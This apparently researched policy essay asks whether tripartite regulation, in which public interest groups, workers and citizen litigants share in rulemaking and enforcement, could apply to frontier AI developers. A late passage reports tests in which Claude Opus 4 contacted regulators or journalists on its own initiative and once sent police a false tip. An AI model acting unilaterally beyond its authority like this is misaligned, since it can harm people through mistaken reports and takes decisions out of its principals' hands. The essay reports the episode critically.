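Studies of whether ratifying ILO conventions helps workers are discouraging. Boockmann (2010) found no clear effect of the minimum age conventions on child labour or school attendance. Peksen and Blanton (2017) found that countries which had ratified more conventions had, if anything, worse protection for workers. Governments with bad records may ratify to deflect criticism, so this correlation doesn't show that conventions do harm. But an international AI body that copied the ILO's voting system could face the same problem, and the countries that host frontier developers could also decline to ratify what it wrote.

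### Negotiated rules at the EPA

American federal agencies normally draft a rule themselves, publish it and invite comments. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency first sets up a committee of firms, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff to agree on a draft. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* lists the benefits advocates expect: quicker rules, fewer lawsuits and more creative solutions. The lawyer Philip Harter did more than anyone to develop the method. *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023) sets out one of his principles, that no result should stand without every participant's consent unless they agreed otherwise. By default, each participant can therefore veto the committee's draft, but not the final rule. The agency usually proposes the agreed draft, but it must still take public comments and can change the text.

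In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested whether negotiated rulemaking saved time and prevented lawsuits. The Environmental Protection Agency had used it more than any other agency, but had completed only twelve rules that way.

| | Negotiated EPA rules | Other EPA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 2.8 years, or 3.1 if three unfinished rules are included | 3.0 years |
| Share that ended up in court | 50 per cent (6 of 12) | 26 per cent of all rules; 35 per cent of significant rules under two major laws |

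Officials and scholars had seen negotiation as a remedy for litigation because they believed that 80 per cent of the EPA's rules were challenged in court. Coglianese traced this figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. The results don't show that negotiation causes lawsuits either, because if each of twelve rules had a 35 per cent chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about one time in five.

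Harter's reply to Coglianese appears in Freeman and Langbein's *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000). He argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a finished one. With these errors corrected, he said, negotiation cut rulemaking time by about 32 per cent. He also said that none of the rules challenged in court was the one the committee had agreed on, so the negotiated parts had not provoked the lawsuits. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese answered that Harter had no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better than others.

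The dispute about dates is hard to settle from outside, but one of Coglianese's cases counts against Harter's claim about lawsuits. In talks about fumes from wood furniture coatings, environmental groups worried that manufacturers would switch to other dangerous chemicals the rule didn't cover. The committee agreed to add a list of chemicals "of potential concern". Three chemical industry associations that were not on the committee then sued over the list. The case is also good evidence that a seat can change a text, because the list went into the rule after the environmental groups raised the problem.

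### More satisfied but no more influential

Public interest groups mainly want influence, and care less than agencies do about speed and lawsuits. Neil Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed more than a hundred participants in eight negotiated EPA rules, and asked the same questions of participants in six conventional ones. Freeman and Langbein report that people who had negotiated were more satisfied with the final rule, even after allowing for the type of rule and how much their own organisation gained from it. Sixty-two per cent of them also said they had gained new technical information or a better understanding of the issues or of other people's positions, compared with 17 per cent of participants in conventional rules.

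But participants in negotiated rulemaking did not feel they had more influence overall. Those in conventional rulemaking reported slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. Freeman and Langbein call the higher satisfaction a "legitimacy benefit" and think it matters more than saving time. They also point out that participants thought negotiation had produced better rules than they would otherwise have got. The finding on influence is uncomfortable for supporters of tripartism, because it suggests that a seat can make a group happier with a rule without giving it more say over its content. The evidence covers only fourteen rules and relies on participants' own estimates of their influence, which may be too high or too low.

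The survey also shows how unequal the participants were. Big businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research for a negotiation. Environmental groups were among the lowest spenders, but they reported using half of their available resources, about twice the average for all participants. None of their representatives said they had all the information they needed, the most common answer from business. Forty-one per cent of these representatives thought they had had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8 per cent of general business participants. These groups resemble the weak group in the arithmetic, which has little chance of pushing a rule too far and not much chance of improving it. The gap was similar in conventional rulemaking, so negotiation neither caused nor removed it.

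US federal agencies have rarely used negotiated rulemaking. It produced 35 of the roughly 47,600 final rules they issued between 1983 and 1996, and *Reg Neg Redux* (2014) found that it was still rare.

### What the environmental groups had to trade

The clearest case of a group changing a text took place outside the formal procedure. In 1991 the EPA proposed that a coal-fired power station cut its sulphur emissions by 70 per cent, averaged over thirty days, to reduce haze over the Grand Canyon. Environmental groups wanted 90 per cent, averaged over three hours. According to Coglianese, the groups and the station's owners negotiated for two months and agreed on 90 per cent, averaged over a year.

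The groups got a larger total cut than the agency had proposed, and the owners were allowed to fall short on some days as long as they made up for it later. Bargaining over a single number could not have produced this result. A safety group and a frontier AI developer might find a similar trade, such as longer testing for the most dangerous capabilities in return for quicker reviews of small updates.

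The two sides reportedly also promised not to challenge the rule if it followed their agreement. The groups' promise was valuable to the owners because the groups could have sued, and without that power they would have had much less to offer in exchange for the extra 20 per cent. There is little direct evidence for Ayres and Braithwaite's belief that a group with a seat also needs standing to sue, but this case fits it well.

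The agreement left out five irrigation districts that bought electricity from the station and expected to pay more for it. They sued and lost. A rule on cleaner petrol, which the press had praised as a success for negotiation, drew wider opposition. Oil companies sued even though their trade association had sat on the committee, and so did road tanker companies, which nobody on the committee represented. Motorists complained of headaches from an additive that refiners used to meet the standard. Venezuela and Brazil then persuaded the World Trade Organization that the rule discriminated against foreign refiners.

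A frontier model can affect far more kinds of people than a petrol additive can, and no committee could seat them all. Ayres and Braithwaite had this problem in mind when they said that a single chosen group would be too narrow for writing rules. The problem is less serious in enforcement, because everyone the law protects shares at least an interest in the firm obeying it.

### A thousand participants in the European code

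The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the largest attempt so far to involve outsiders in writing rules for frontier developers. Euronews (2025) reports that the European Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft it from September 2024, and that some 1,000 participants could give feedback in plenary sessions and workshops. The participants came from industry, civil society and universities, and worked in four groups. The experts, many of them academics, decided what went into each draft. By the nursing home test, the participants were consulted, though more thoroughly than usual.

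A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned that the code risked making "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl studied lobbying papers and interviewed participants, and concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting.

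The campaigners had good grounds for this. The Commission invited developers to separate workshops with the experts, reasoning that developers would have to follow the code. Most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access as the work neared its end. The campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They alleged that consultancies helping the Commission with the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

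The Commission had good reason to talk to developers separately. Developers know what is technically possible, and because signing was optional, a code that none of them would sign would have achieved little. But this gave them something close to a veto, without any formal vote, because the code would have been less useful if a developer had walked out. A campaign group that did the same would only have embarrassed the Commission.

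### What changed between the drafts

Access is only indirect evidence of influence, so it helps to look at how the text changed. In early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The third draft, published that March, removed the performance indicators that would have helped outsiders measure whether a developer was keeping its commitments. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* told participants not to expect the indicators in the final version, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The timing fits the campaigners' account, but the experts drafting the code had their own reasons to want a shorter, clearer document.

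Civil society's main objection concerned fundamental rights. The second draft required every developer of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved this risk to a list that developers could choose to consider. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the experts reasoned that a developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the businesses that build products on it should answer for violations of rights. Human rights groups called the change a "downgrading" of fundamental rights.

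The experts' argument is reasonable for a bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan, because the bank knows about the loans and the developer does not. It is weaker when a bias comes from the model itself and appears in thousands of products, since no single business can see the pattern or retrain the model.

The final code, published in July 2025, partly met the objection. The risks it names still do not include those to fundamental rights, but a developer must also consider a broad set of factors and list other systemic risks its model could pose. Gilbert + Tobin say this version "tries to split the difference". Some part of the process moved the text back towards what civil society had asked for.

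It is less clear that civil society's participation was responsible. Members of the European Parliament had also pressed the Commission not to let the code weaken the Act. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, who co-led the Parliament's work on the Act, as saying that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that developers had "obtained important concessions". The legislators could put pressure on the Commission in ways that a campaign group could not. Probably the groups found the problem and the legislators gave the experts a reason to deal with it.

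The compromise also left the main question open. Each developer decides which additional risks belong on its list, and the EU's AI Office decides whether the list is good enough. Campaigners had ten months to comment on the code's wording, but they have no place in the later discussions between developers and the AI Office.

The process helped the European Commission defend the code. The Commission described each draft as a work in progress that "reflects the views of stakeholders", which was true in the sense that the experts had received those views. Groups whose main proposals had failed still counted towards the thousand participants, and they could distance themselves from the code only by criticising it in public, as several did.

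### Forums, panels and standards committees

The AI Act also sets up two permanent bodies for outsiders. One, the advisory forum, brings together companies, start-ups, universities and civil society groups to give non-binding advice to the Commission and the member states. The Commission chooses the members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The forum must meet at least twice a year and can write opinions when the Commission or the member states ask.

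The scientific panel has more power, but its members are independent experts who represent no one and are barred from working for AI developers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert, and the Commission can then open an investigation. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. A campaign group with evidence that a model is dangerous could usefully take it to a panel member, but could not make the panel act.

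Neither body takes part in the negotiations that most resemble the ones Ayres and Braithwaite wrote about. Before the Commission orders a developer to reduce a risk, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the developer offers commitments that satisfy the Commission, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. The firm and the regulator are bargaining over how to comply with an existing law, and no outside group has a right to take part. This would be the natural place for a tripartite seat in Europe, because the legal duties already exist and the group would need to check one company's promises rather than negotiate for the whole of society.

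Technical standards are a third route. A company that follows an official European standard under the Act is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so the committee that writes the standard decides much of what the law means in practice. The main committee for AI belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. The EU pays for groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses to take part. They can attend, comment and propose text, but only national standards bodies can vote. To influence a vote, a group has to join the delegations of several countries, which takes time and technical staff that few groups have. In early 2025, more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies and only about a tenth from civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

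This committee has worked mainly on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, so it matters less to frontier developers for now. That could change, because the Act lets developers use the code of practice to show compliance until a European standard for general-purpose models exists. If the standards organisations write one, the most important drafting will move from a process that a thousand people could join to one that is slower, more technical and harder for outsiders to follow.

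### The table at the White House

Six companies signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, but no public interest group did. The executives at the meeting included Elon Musk of SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes them crowded around a single table and sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

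A group in that room could have asked obvious questions, such as who would read the auditors' reports and what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. Experience with the wood furniture rule suggests that asking can be enough when the answer costs the other side little. On anything expensive, the group would have had little leverage. The environmental groups at the Grand Canyon could promise not to sue, and the workers at the ILO can vote against a text. The accord creates no legal duty to sue over and requires no outsider's consent, so a group could have offered the companies only its endorsement, and all six signed without one.

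## Workers as safety representatives inside the firm

A firm's workers are already inside the firm, while an outside group must first gain access to its negotiations with the regulator. Workers also see many of the dangers every day, often before any record reaches the regulator. Workplace safety laws in several countries therefore give workers their own safety representatives, and researchers have measured unions' effects on safety since the 1970s. Most of these studies examine the effect of having a union, which usually brings only some of the rights in tripartism, but they are the closest available evidence to a long trial of tripartism.

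### What a representative can do

Victoria's safety law of 1985 gave elected representatives unusually strong powers. A representative could inspect their part of the workplace, ask the employer for information about its hazards and accompany the government inspector. If the representative found a breach and could not persuade the employer to fix it, they could issue a notice naming the breach and setting a deadline. The employer then had to comply or call in an inspector, who would confirm, change or cancel the notice. If the danger was immediate, the representative could order people to stop work.

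These steps form a small enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom and a work stoppage at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a manager may have little reason to win a particular worker's trust, but has good reason once that worker can halt production. The employer's right to call an inspector limits the harm from a representative who is mistaken or bears a grudge.

Victoria's 14,000 representatives could reach far more workplaces than its 200 inspectors. If each representative spent only an hour a week on safety, together they would work 14,000 hours. The inspectors, at forty hours each, would work 8,000, including travel and paperwork. The gap is probably wider in some countries. *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (Sojourner and Yang, 2020) reports that American inspectors made about 83,000 visits in 2014 to a private sector with 9.1 million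 workplaces. At that rate, the average workplace would see an inspector once every 109 years.

Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that most safety representatives would never take action against their own employer, and thought that salaried union lawyers would probably have to do it. They also expected few workers to read an inspection report pinned to a noticeboard, but counted on a handful to read it and make a fuss.

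### Unions bring in the inspector

The American evidence on enforcement begins with Weil's *Enforcing OSHA* (1991), named after the federal workplace safety agency. Weil compared union and non-union factories in 1985. The union factories were more likely to be inspected, and workers' representatives were more likely to take part in the inspections. Inspectors also cited more violations there and imposed higher penalties. Sojourner and Yang describe all these differences as large, but unions may not have caused them, because workers in dangerous factories have more reason to join a union and inspectors have more reason to visit those factories.

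Sojourner and Yang avoided this problem by using union elections. American workers can vote on whether a union should represent them, and a workplace where the union got 52 per cent of the vote should be much like one where it got 48 per cent, except that the first now has a union. They compared workplaces where the result was fairly close, drawn from 31,052 that voted between 1985 and 2009.

A union win led to about 7 more inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, against an average of 30. A union representative was roughly 27 percentage points more likely to accompany the inspector. Inspectors cited about 2 more violations a year per 100 workplaces. They were no more likely to find a violation on a given visit, but when they did, they found more violations or judged them more serious.

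All the extra inspections followed complaints. The agency's planned visits, which it schedules without regard to unions, did not increase, which makes it more likely that the unions caused the change. Workers without a union also had a legal right to take part in inspections, but Sojourner and Yang found that these workers rarely used it.

One weakness of the method is that unions won narrowly more often than chance would explain, so one side may have influenced the closest results. But workplaces where unions won and lost had similar records before the vote, and excluding the closest elections changed the findings little. Surprisingly, inspections and violations increased mainly where the union had won narrowly. Unions with more support may have been able to get hazards fixed without calling in inspectors.

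### Whether fewer people get hurt

More inspections are worthwhile only if they prevent injuries, and the evidence that they do is much weaker. Sojourner and Yang found no reduction in injuries, though their records missed most fatal accidents. Li, Rohlin and Singleton (2018), who also studied close elections, had better accident data and found no effect either.

The TUC, Britain's national federation of unions, makes a much bolder claim. It cites 1995 research as showing that employers with union safety committees had half the injury rate of those that managed safety alone. In that research, Reilly, Paci and Holl used a 1990 national survey of workplaces to study 432 private manufacturers. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to repeat the analysis on the same survey and got very different results.

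| Who dealt with safety | Injuries per 1,000 workers, Reilly and colleagues | Injuries per 1,000 workers, Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Managers alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Committee, with all worker members chosen by unions | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Committee, with some chosen by unions | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Committee, with none chosen by unions | 5.7 | 4.1 |

Even the original figures only partly supported the unions' case, since committees with no union nominees did better than committees with some, and most of the benefit disappeared in the replication. Both analyses used about forty variables on just over 430 workplaces, so some categories contained only a few workplaces, and small differences in how workplaces were sorted could change the results. The only arrangement that still had a statistically significant effect existed in twelve workplaces. Nichols and colleagues thought the evidence supported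 only the general conclusion that safety should not be left to managers. In a later article, *Trade Unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (2007), they called the results of research on unions and injuries "often indeterminate".

The best evidence that worker representatives save lives comes from American coal mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, studied 2,645 underground mines between 1993 and 2010, controlling for factors including size, age, productivity and past safety record. Union mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths, but they reported over 25 per cent more injuries of other kinds.

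Morantz attributes the higher injury totals in union mines to miners there reporting more of the injuries that are easy to leave out. A company can dispute whether a bad back came from work, but it cannot hide a death. Anyone who judged these mines by total injuries would have concluded that the union made them more dangerous.

The study could not compare mines before and after they unionised, because only 6 per cent of the mines changed union status, often during some other upheaval. If the most dangerous mines were the most likely to unionise, as most researchers believe, the real benefit is larger than the estimate. But a company that neglects safety may also be good at keeping unions out, which would make the benefit look larger than it is.

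Coal miners' representatives also had much more power than a typical safety committee. Morantz explains that the main union contract allowed a mine's safety committee to carry out its own inspections and, in extreme cases, shut down a hazardous section. Regional union staff dealt with the federal mine agency's district offices, with support from national staff in Washington. Federal inspectors supervise mines far more intensively than other workplaces. These powers and this support probably explain why the results are better than in British factories, though nobody has tested them separately. Studies of mines in the 1970s generally found no benefit from the same union. That may be because of poor injury records and frequent strikes, or because the union was still learning how to use the new federal law.

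### Why complaints and bad enforcement go together

The main contrary evidence is Scholz's 1991 comparison of American states, in which enforcement worked less well where workers complained more. That is compatible with the coal study if workers complained more because enforcement was working poorly.

Suppose workers in two states report a broken guard rail by phone. In one state, an inspector calls the employer, who fixes it, and nobody files a complaint. In the other, nothing happens, so the workers file a formal complaint, and some of them get hurt while they wait. The second state will have more complaints and more injuries, but stopping people from complaining would only make things worse.

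Complaints can do some harm, though, because American law requires the safety agency to inspect when a worker makes a formal written complaint about a hazard. If the agency has a fixed number of inspectors, complaints from a well-organised workplace with minor problems can draw them away from a dangerous one where nobody dares to complain. Sojourner and Yang's results fit this possibility, because the unions in their study brought in more inspectors without any measurable fall in injuries. A frontier AI regulator with a small staff could lose a lot of time in the same way.

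Scholz offered another explanation, which Ayres and Braithwaite adopted. Workers who have no part in ordinary negotiations get only an occasional chance to use the law, so each complaint is like a game with only one round. It makes sense for them to demand the strictest enforcement each time, because the employer and the agency may undo any gentler settlement when the workers are not there.

Joseph Rees (1988) studied an experiment on Californian construction sites in the early 1980s, in which joint committees of managers and workers took over much of the routine inspection from the state's safety agency. The programme's designers estimated that enforcing the official rules could prevent only 40 to 60 per cent of the injuries that kept people off work. The committees could also deal with other hazards, because they could act without showing that a rule covered the hazard.

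According to Ayres and Braithwaite's account of the study, most meetings were uneventful: someone raised a problem, someone suggested a fix, and everyone agreed. In the few serious disputes, managers refused to make changes the rules did not require, and the committee could ask an official to decide what the rules meant. Some managers announced their own interpretation, and the workers gave in. The companies had agreed to take part, so the experiment may be a poor guide to how a hostile employer would behave. But it led Ayres and Braithwaite to think that weak and apathetic representatives were a bigger danger than zealous ones.

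### The hardest case

Braithwaite chose nursing homes to test whether tripartism could work for people with almost no power. If an elected residents' council could hold a home to account, almost any group could. Many residents were ill, poor and afraid to complain about the staff they depended on. Ayres and Braithwaite report that American homes physically restrained 38 per cent of residents, mostly by tying them into chairs.

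Under the proposal, inspectors would rely more on the council and individual residents than on medical records, which the home controlled. The council could bring a lawyer or other advocate to the meeting at the end of an inspection, and the state would pay advocacy groups to supply the lawyers. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that without this help, residents would seldom use their rights when they most needed them.

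Nobody has run that test in full. Since 1987 American federal law has let nursing home residents form councils and required homes to consider their complaints. Inspectors usually talk to the council when they visit, but the council cannot enforce the law in their place. The use of restraints fell to a few per cent over the next two decades, but the same law had restricted restraints and inspectors were looking for them, so we can't attribute much of the fall to the councils.

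John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite make ritualism a main theme of *Regulating Aged Care* (2007). In ritualism, an organisation follows a procedure faithfully but loses sight of its purpose. A care home can hold a residents' council meeting every month, write up the minutes and still serve cold food. The risk is greatest where the people at the meeting cannot get anything changed afterwards, so it would also apply to an AI developer's staff forum.

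### Who could do this at a frontier AI developer

The obvious candidates for safety representatives are the employees who test models for dangerous abilities, monitor how the company uses its models internally, and handle its security. They see models months before outsiders do. They are also expensive to replace, which gives them more bargaining power than miners or nursing home residents.

AI workers have sometimes changed company policy by protesting. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which applied AI to military drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in 2025, when few people were still protesting. A safety representative would still have had the right to ask about the policy after the protests died down.

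In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to let staff raise safety concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that OpenAI made departing employees promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the letter, had refused even though his shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report.

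Union organising has begun at AI developers, but mostly over issues other than model safety. Google workers in the United States formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021 without winning a general right to bargain with the company. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, largely because of the company's military work. In Britain a union that the employer recognises can appoint safety representatives, who may inspect the workplace and see the employer's safety information. But their job is to protect employees at work, so they would have no special right to see a model's results on tests for biological weapons risks.

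### What the law protects

Lawmakers have so far protected AI workers who speak up but have not given them a role in decisions. California's SB 53 has its own whistleblower rules, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through their work |
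| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who can act on the report | The company or a public authority, and the public in some cases, such as imminent danger |
| What they hear back | Monthly updates, if they use the anonymous channel that large developers must provide | Normally a response within three months |

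SB 53 also stops developers from using contracts to prevent these reports, which would have made part of OpenAI's old exit terms unenforceable. But it covers only a small part of the workforce. An engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else has to rely on California's general law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. The EU protects far more people, but only if the danger they report involves a breach of the rules. The European directive may also be of little practical help to an employee in San Francisco dismissed by an American employer.

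Unlike whistleblowers, safety representatives ask for documents as a normal part of the job, so they can find a problem without accusing anyone. Whistleblowers have to discover the problem by chance, decide that it is serious enough to risk their career, and then hand it over to someone else. They are entitled to only a brief response about what the regulator did, and they have no power to stop the work in the meantime. Legal protection for formal reports also cannot restore informal contact with outsiders, which OpenAI staff are now afraid of, according to the three researchers the company dismissed.

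A permanent role for staff is now attracting some political interest. Democratic Intelligence's *AI: Worker Voice as Critical Internal Condition*, a conference in the British Parliament on 20 November 2026, was about governance and worker voice inside frontier AI laboratories. Baroness Beeban Kidron hosted it, and institutes at Oxford and Harvard convened it. It had a hundred places for policymakers, laboratory staff, unions and scholars. Listed speakers included the Communication Workers Union's officer for technology workers and Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister, and the programme was to end with a public pledge. A pledge might help set expectations, but a laboratory could break it without legal consequences. By contrast, the coal miners' committees could close part of a mine because their employers had signed a contract.

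### How laboratory staff differ from miners

A miner who reports a cracked roof may be in danger from it, whereas most of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people outside the company, who have no vote in choosing its safety representative. A catastrophe that affected everyone would also harm laboratory staff, but the chief executive faces the same risk, and that has not stopped companies from racing each other.

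Staff also own part of the company. An employee with shares worth $2 million loses $100,000 if a delayed release takes 5 per cent off the company's value. Coal miners lose wages when a section closes, but they seldom have such a large stake in the mine's profits. Shares do give staff a reason to prevent an accident that would ruin the company, but much less reason to prevent harm that nobody could trace to the company, as with the chemical companies that cut accidents but not pollution.

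In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed that employees can put strong pressure on a board and may use it to support the chief executive. The board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days. The board had not claimed that the dismissal was about safety, and staff had many reasons to want stability, but a sale of employees' shares at a very high valuation was also at stake. A representative elected by the whole company might have been among those demanding Altman's return.

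One remedy would be to let only safety and security staff vote, but that would leave out most of the people who build the models. Another would be to bar representatives from holding shares, but that would be hard to do without a large payment to make up for the lost shares. The payment would have to come from someone independent of the company, because otherwise the representative would still depend on the company.

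Confidentiality also makes it hard for laboratory representatives to get outside advice. A miner who is unsure about a roof can ask the union's regional staff, who have seen hundreds of mines. A laboratory representative who described an unreleased model to a union official would probably break their contract, and neither SB 53 nor the EU directive generally protects that conversation. The representative would have to judge alone whether a test result was alarming, while managers had a whole department to explain why it was not. Legally permitting a few union or outside experts to see the evidence would help a great deal and cost much less than training thousands of representatives.

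Victoria's improvement notice could be adapted to AI. A representative who thought a developer had skipped a test in its own safety framework could issue a notice. The developer would then have to run the test or ask the regulator for a quick ruling. This would work best for clear breaches of written rules. In Victoria, an employer who disputed a notice could call an inspector who knew what a safe machine looked like. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, has no comparable inspectorate for frontier models, so a disputed notice could hold up a harmless release for months or lapse because nobody could judge it. Europe's AI Office is better placed to rule on a notice, though it would need enough technical staff to do so within days.

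### When models do the research

Worker representation depends on workers being present when things go wrong, which is becoming less common at frontier developers. As models write more code and run more experiments, fewer employees will see each result directly. Many will read summaries instead, sometimes written by the models they are supposed to check.

A smaller research staff could make whistleblowing much less likely. Suppose that each person who sees a serious problem has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one person reports it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent, if forty people see it, but only 19 per cent if four do. Real colleagues influence one another, so the first figure is probably too high, but a smaller team would still have fewer potential whistleblowers. It would also weaken the staff's threat to leave, since a company that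 needs fewer researchers can more easily do without the ones who object.

Staff could use AI to monitor AI, and to some extent they already have to, because nobody can read hundreds of millions of transcripts. A safety representative would then need the right to choose what the monitoring system looks for and to run searches without managers' approval, or they would see only the problems the company had decided to look for. One representative with that right could examine far more of the company's work than a miner could see of a mine.

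An AI model that reports wrongdoing is a poor substitute for an elected representative. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact regulators or journalists when it had access to email, instructions to act boldly and evidence of serious fraud. But a developer can train this behaviour out of its model. A model can also be wrong, as Claude was in its false tip to the Philadelphia police. An official who received a warning from a model would still need a person inside the company who had seen the evidence and was free to talk about it.

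## The right to take a developer to court

A worker or evaluator who finds a danger usually has to report it and leave the next step to an official. The third right of tripartism gives a public interest group the same standing to enforce the law as the regulator, so the group can go to court when the official does nothing. American environmental law has given citizens something close to this right since the 1970s, but the main frontier AI laws include no such right.

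### A threat that rarely reaches a judge

The right to sue has much of its effect without a trial. Suppose a company has broken the law and fixing the violation would cost it $300,000. If a civil society group sued, each side would spend $200,000 on lawyers, and the group would have an 80% chance of winning. A losing company would have to fix the violation and pay the group's legal fees. Fighting the suit would therefore cost the company an average of 0.8 × ($300,000 + $200,000) + $200,000, or $600,000, so it would do better to fix the violation as soon as the group asks.

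The company has to believe that the group would sue, and this depends largely on who pays the group's lawyers. Suppose the repair is worth $100,000 to the group, which has an 80% chance of winning it in court. If the group always paid its own costs, it would spend $200,000 for an expected gain of $80,000, and the company could ignore the group. If the group recovers its costs whenever it wins, its expected legal bill falls to $40,000 and suing makes sense.

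Threats of sanctions need the least enforcement against firms that mostly obey the law. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, found that an extra sanction for water pollution deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at firms that seldom offended, mainly because regulators rarely had to carry out the threat. The study looked at public regulators, but the same reasoning should apply to a group with a small legal budget.

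A group can also have influence without using its seat. *Tripartism* reports that in the early 1980s, Australia's federation of consumer organisations had the resources to sit on only about fifty of the committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes declined a place but asked for the drafts and minutes. The standards body told the federation when a committee needed a consumer representative, because it expected political trouble if the federation found out later. This political threat worked because the standards body cared about its reputation, but a lawsuit can also influence a company that doesn't care about its own.

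### From a discharge report to a courtroom

Congress passed the Clean Water Act in 1972, partly because officials were not using the powers they already had. Gardner's *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (2025) quotes a senator who complained that the government could have stopped the pollution of Lake Superior, while the public could only watch. The Act therefore lets citizens enforce it too.

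A case usually starts with the polluter's own figures. A factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which normally sets limits for particular pollutants. The factory must measure and report its discharges, and anyone can read the reports. Coplan's *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators* lists this reporting and the ease of proving a violation among the factors that favour citizen suits under the Act. Often a group only has to compare the reported discharge with the permit limit. A South Carolina plant that belonged to Laidlaw, a waste company, exceeded its permit's mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995.

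Under the U.S. Code's section on *Citizen suits*, anyone whose interests a violation harms or may harm can sue. The plaintiff must first notify the company, the state and the EPA, then wait sixty days. The wait does not apply to some rules on toxic pollutants and new plants. If the state or the EPA has already taken the company to court and is prosecuting the case diligently, the plaintiff cannot start a separate case but can join a government case in federal court.

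In April 1992, Friends of the Earth and a local environmental group notified Laidlaw that they intended to sue. Laidlaw's lawyer then asked the state to sue the company, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. On the last day before the groups could sue, Laidlaw settled with the state for $100,000 and a promise to make "every effort" to comply. The groups sued anyway. A judge found that the state had not prosecuted diligently, and later imposed a penalty of $405,800. The settlement was almost exactly the sort of bargain that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a third party to prevent. But a better disguised settlement might have blocked the suit, and most of the appeal courts that have considered the question let a government settlement end a citizen's case even when it is reached after the citizen has sued.

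The groups could not keep any of the penalty, because it goes to the US Treasury. A judge can order a company to stop polluting and to pay the winning side's lawyers and expert witnesses. The government also gets 45 days to examine a proposed settlement before the judge can approve it. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1987, citizens have not been able to sue over violations that are wholly in the past. An AI law with the same rule would not let citizens sue over a model's break-in that began and ended in one weekend.

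Citizens can also sue the EPA when it fails to do something the Act requires. Challenges to government policy are much more common than suits against polluters. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) found that suits against individual private parties made up only 18 per cent of environmental citizen suits over sixteen years.

### Whether the suits make rivers cleaner

Gardner followed 2,907 notices under the Clean Water Act and found that 38 per cent led to a lawsuit. Most potential suits settle before filing, so court records greatly understate how often citizens use the Act. Even so, citizens do much less enforcement than the government. Courts have rarely decided more than twenty citizen cases a year, while the EPA reported an average of 255 settlements a year between 2000 and 2005. Experienced groups were more likely to go to court where the EPA had already imposed more penalties, possibly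 because they could use the agency's evidence.

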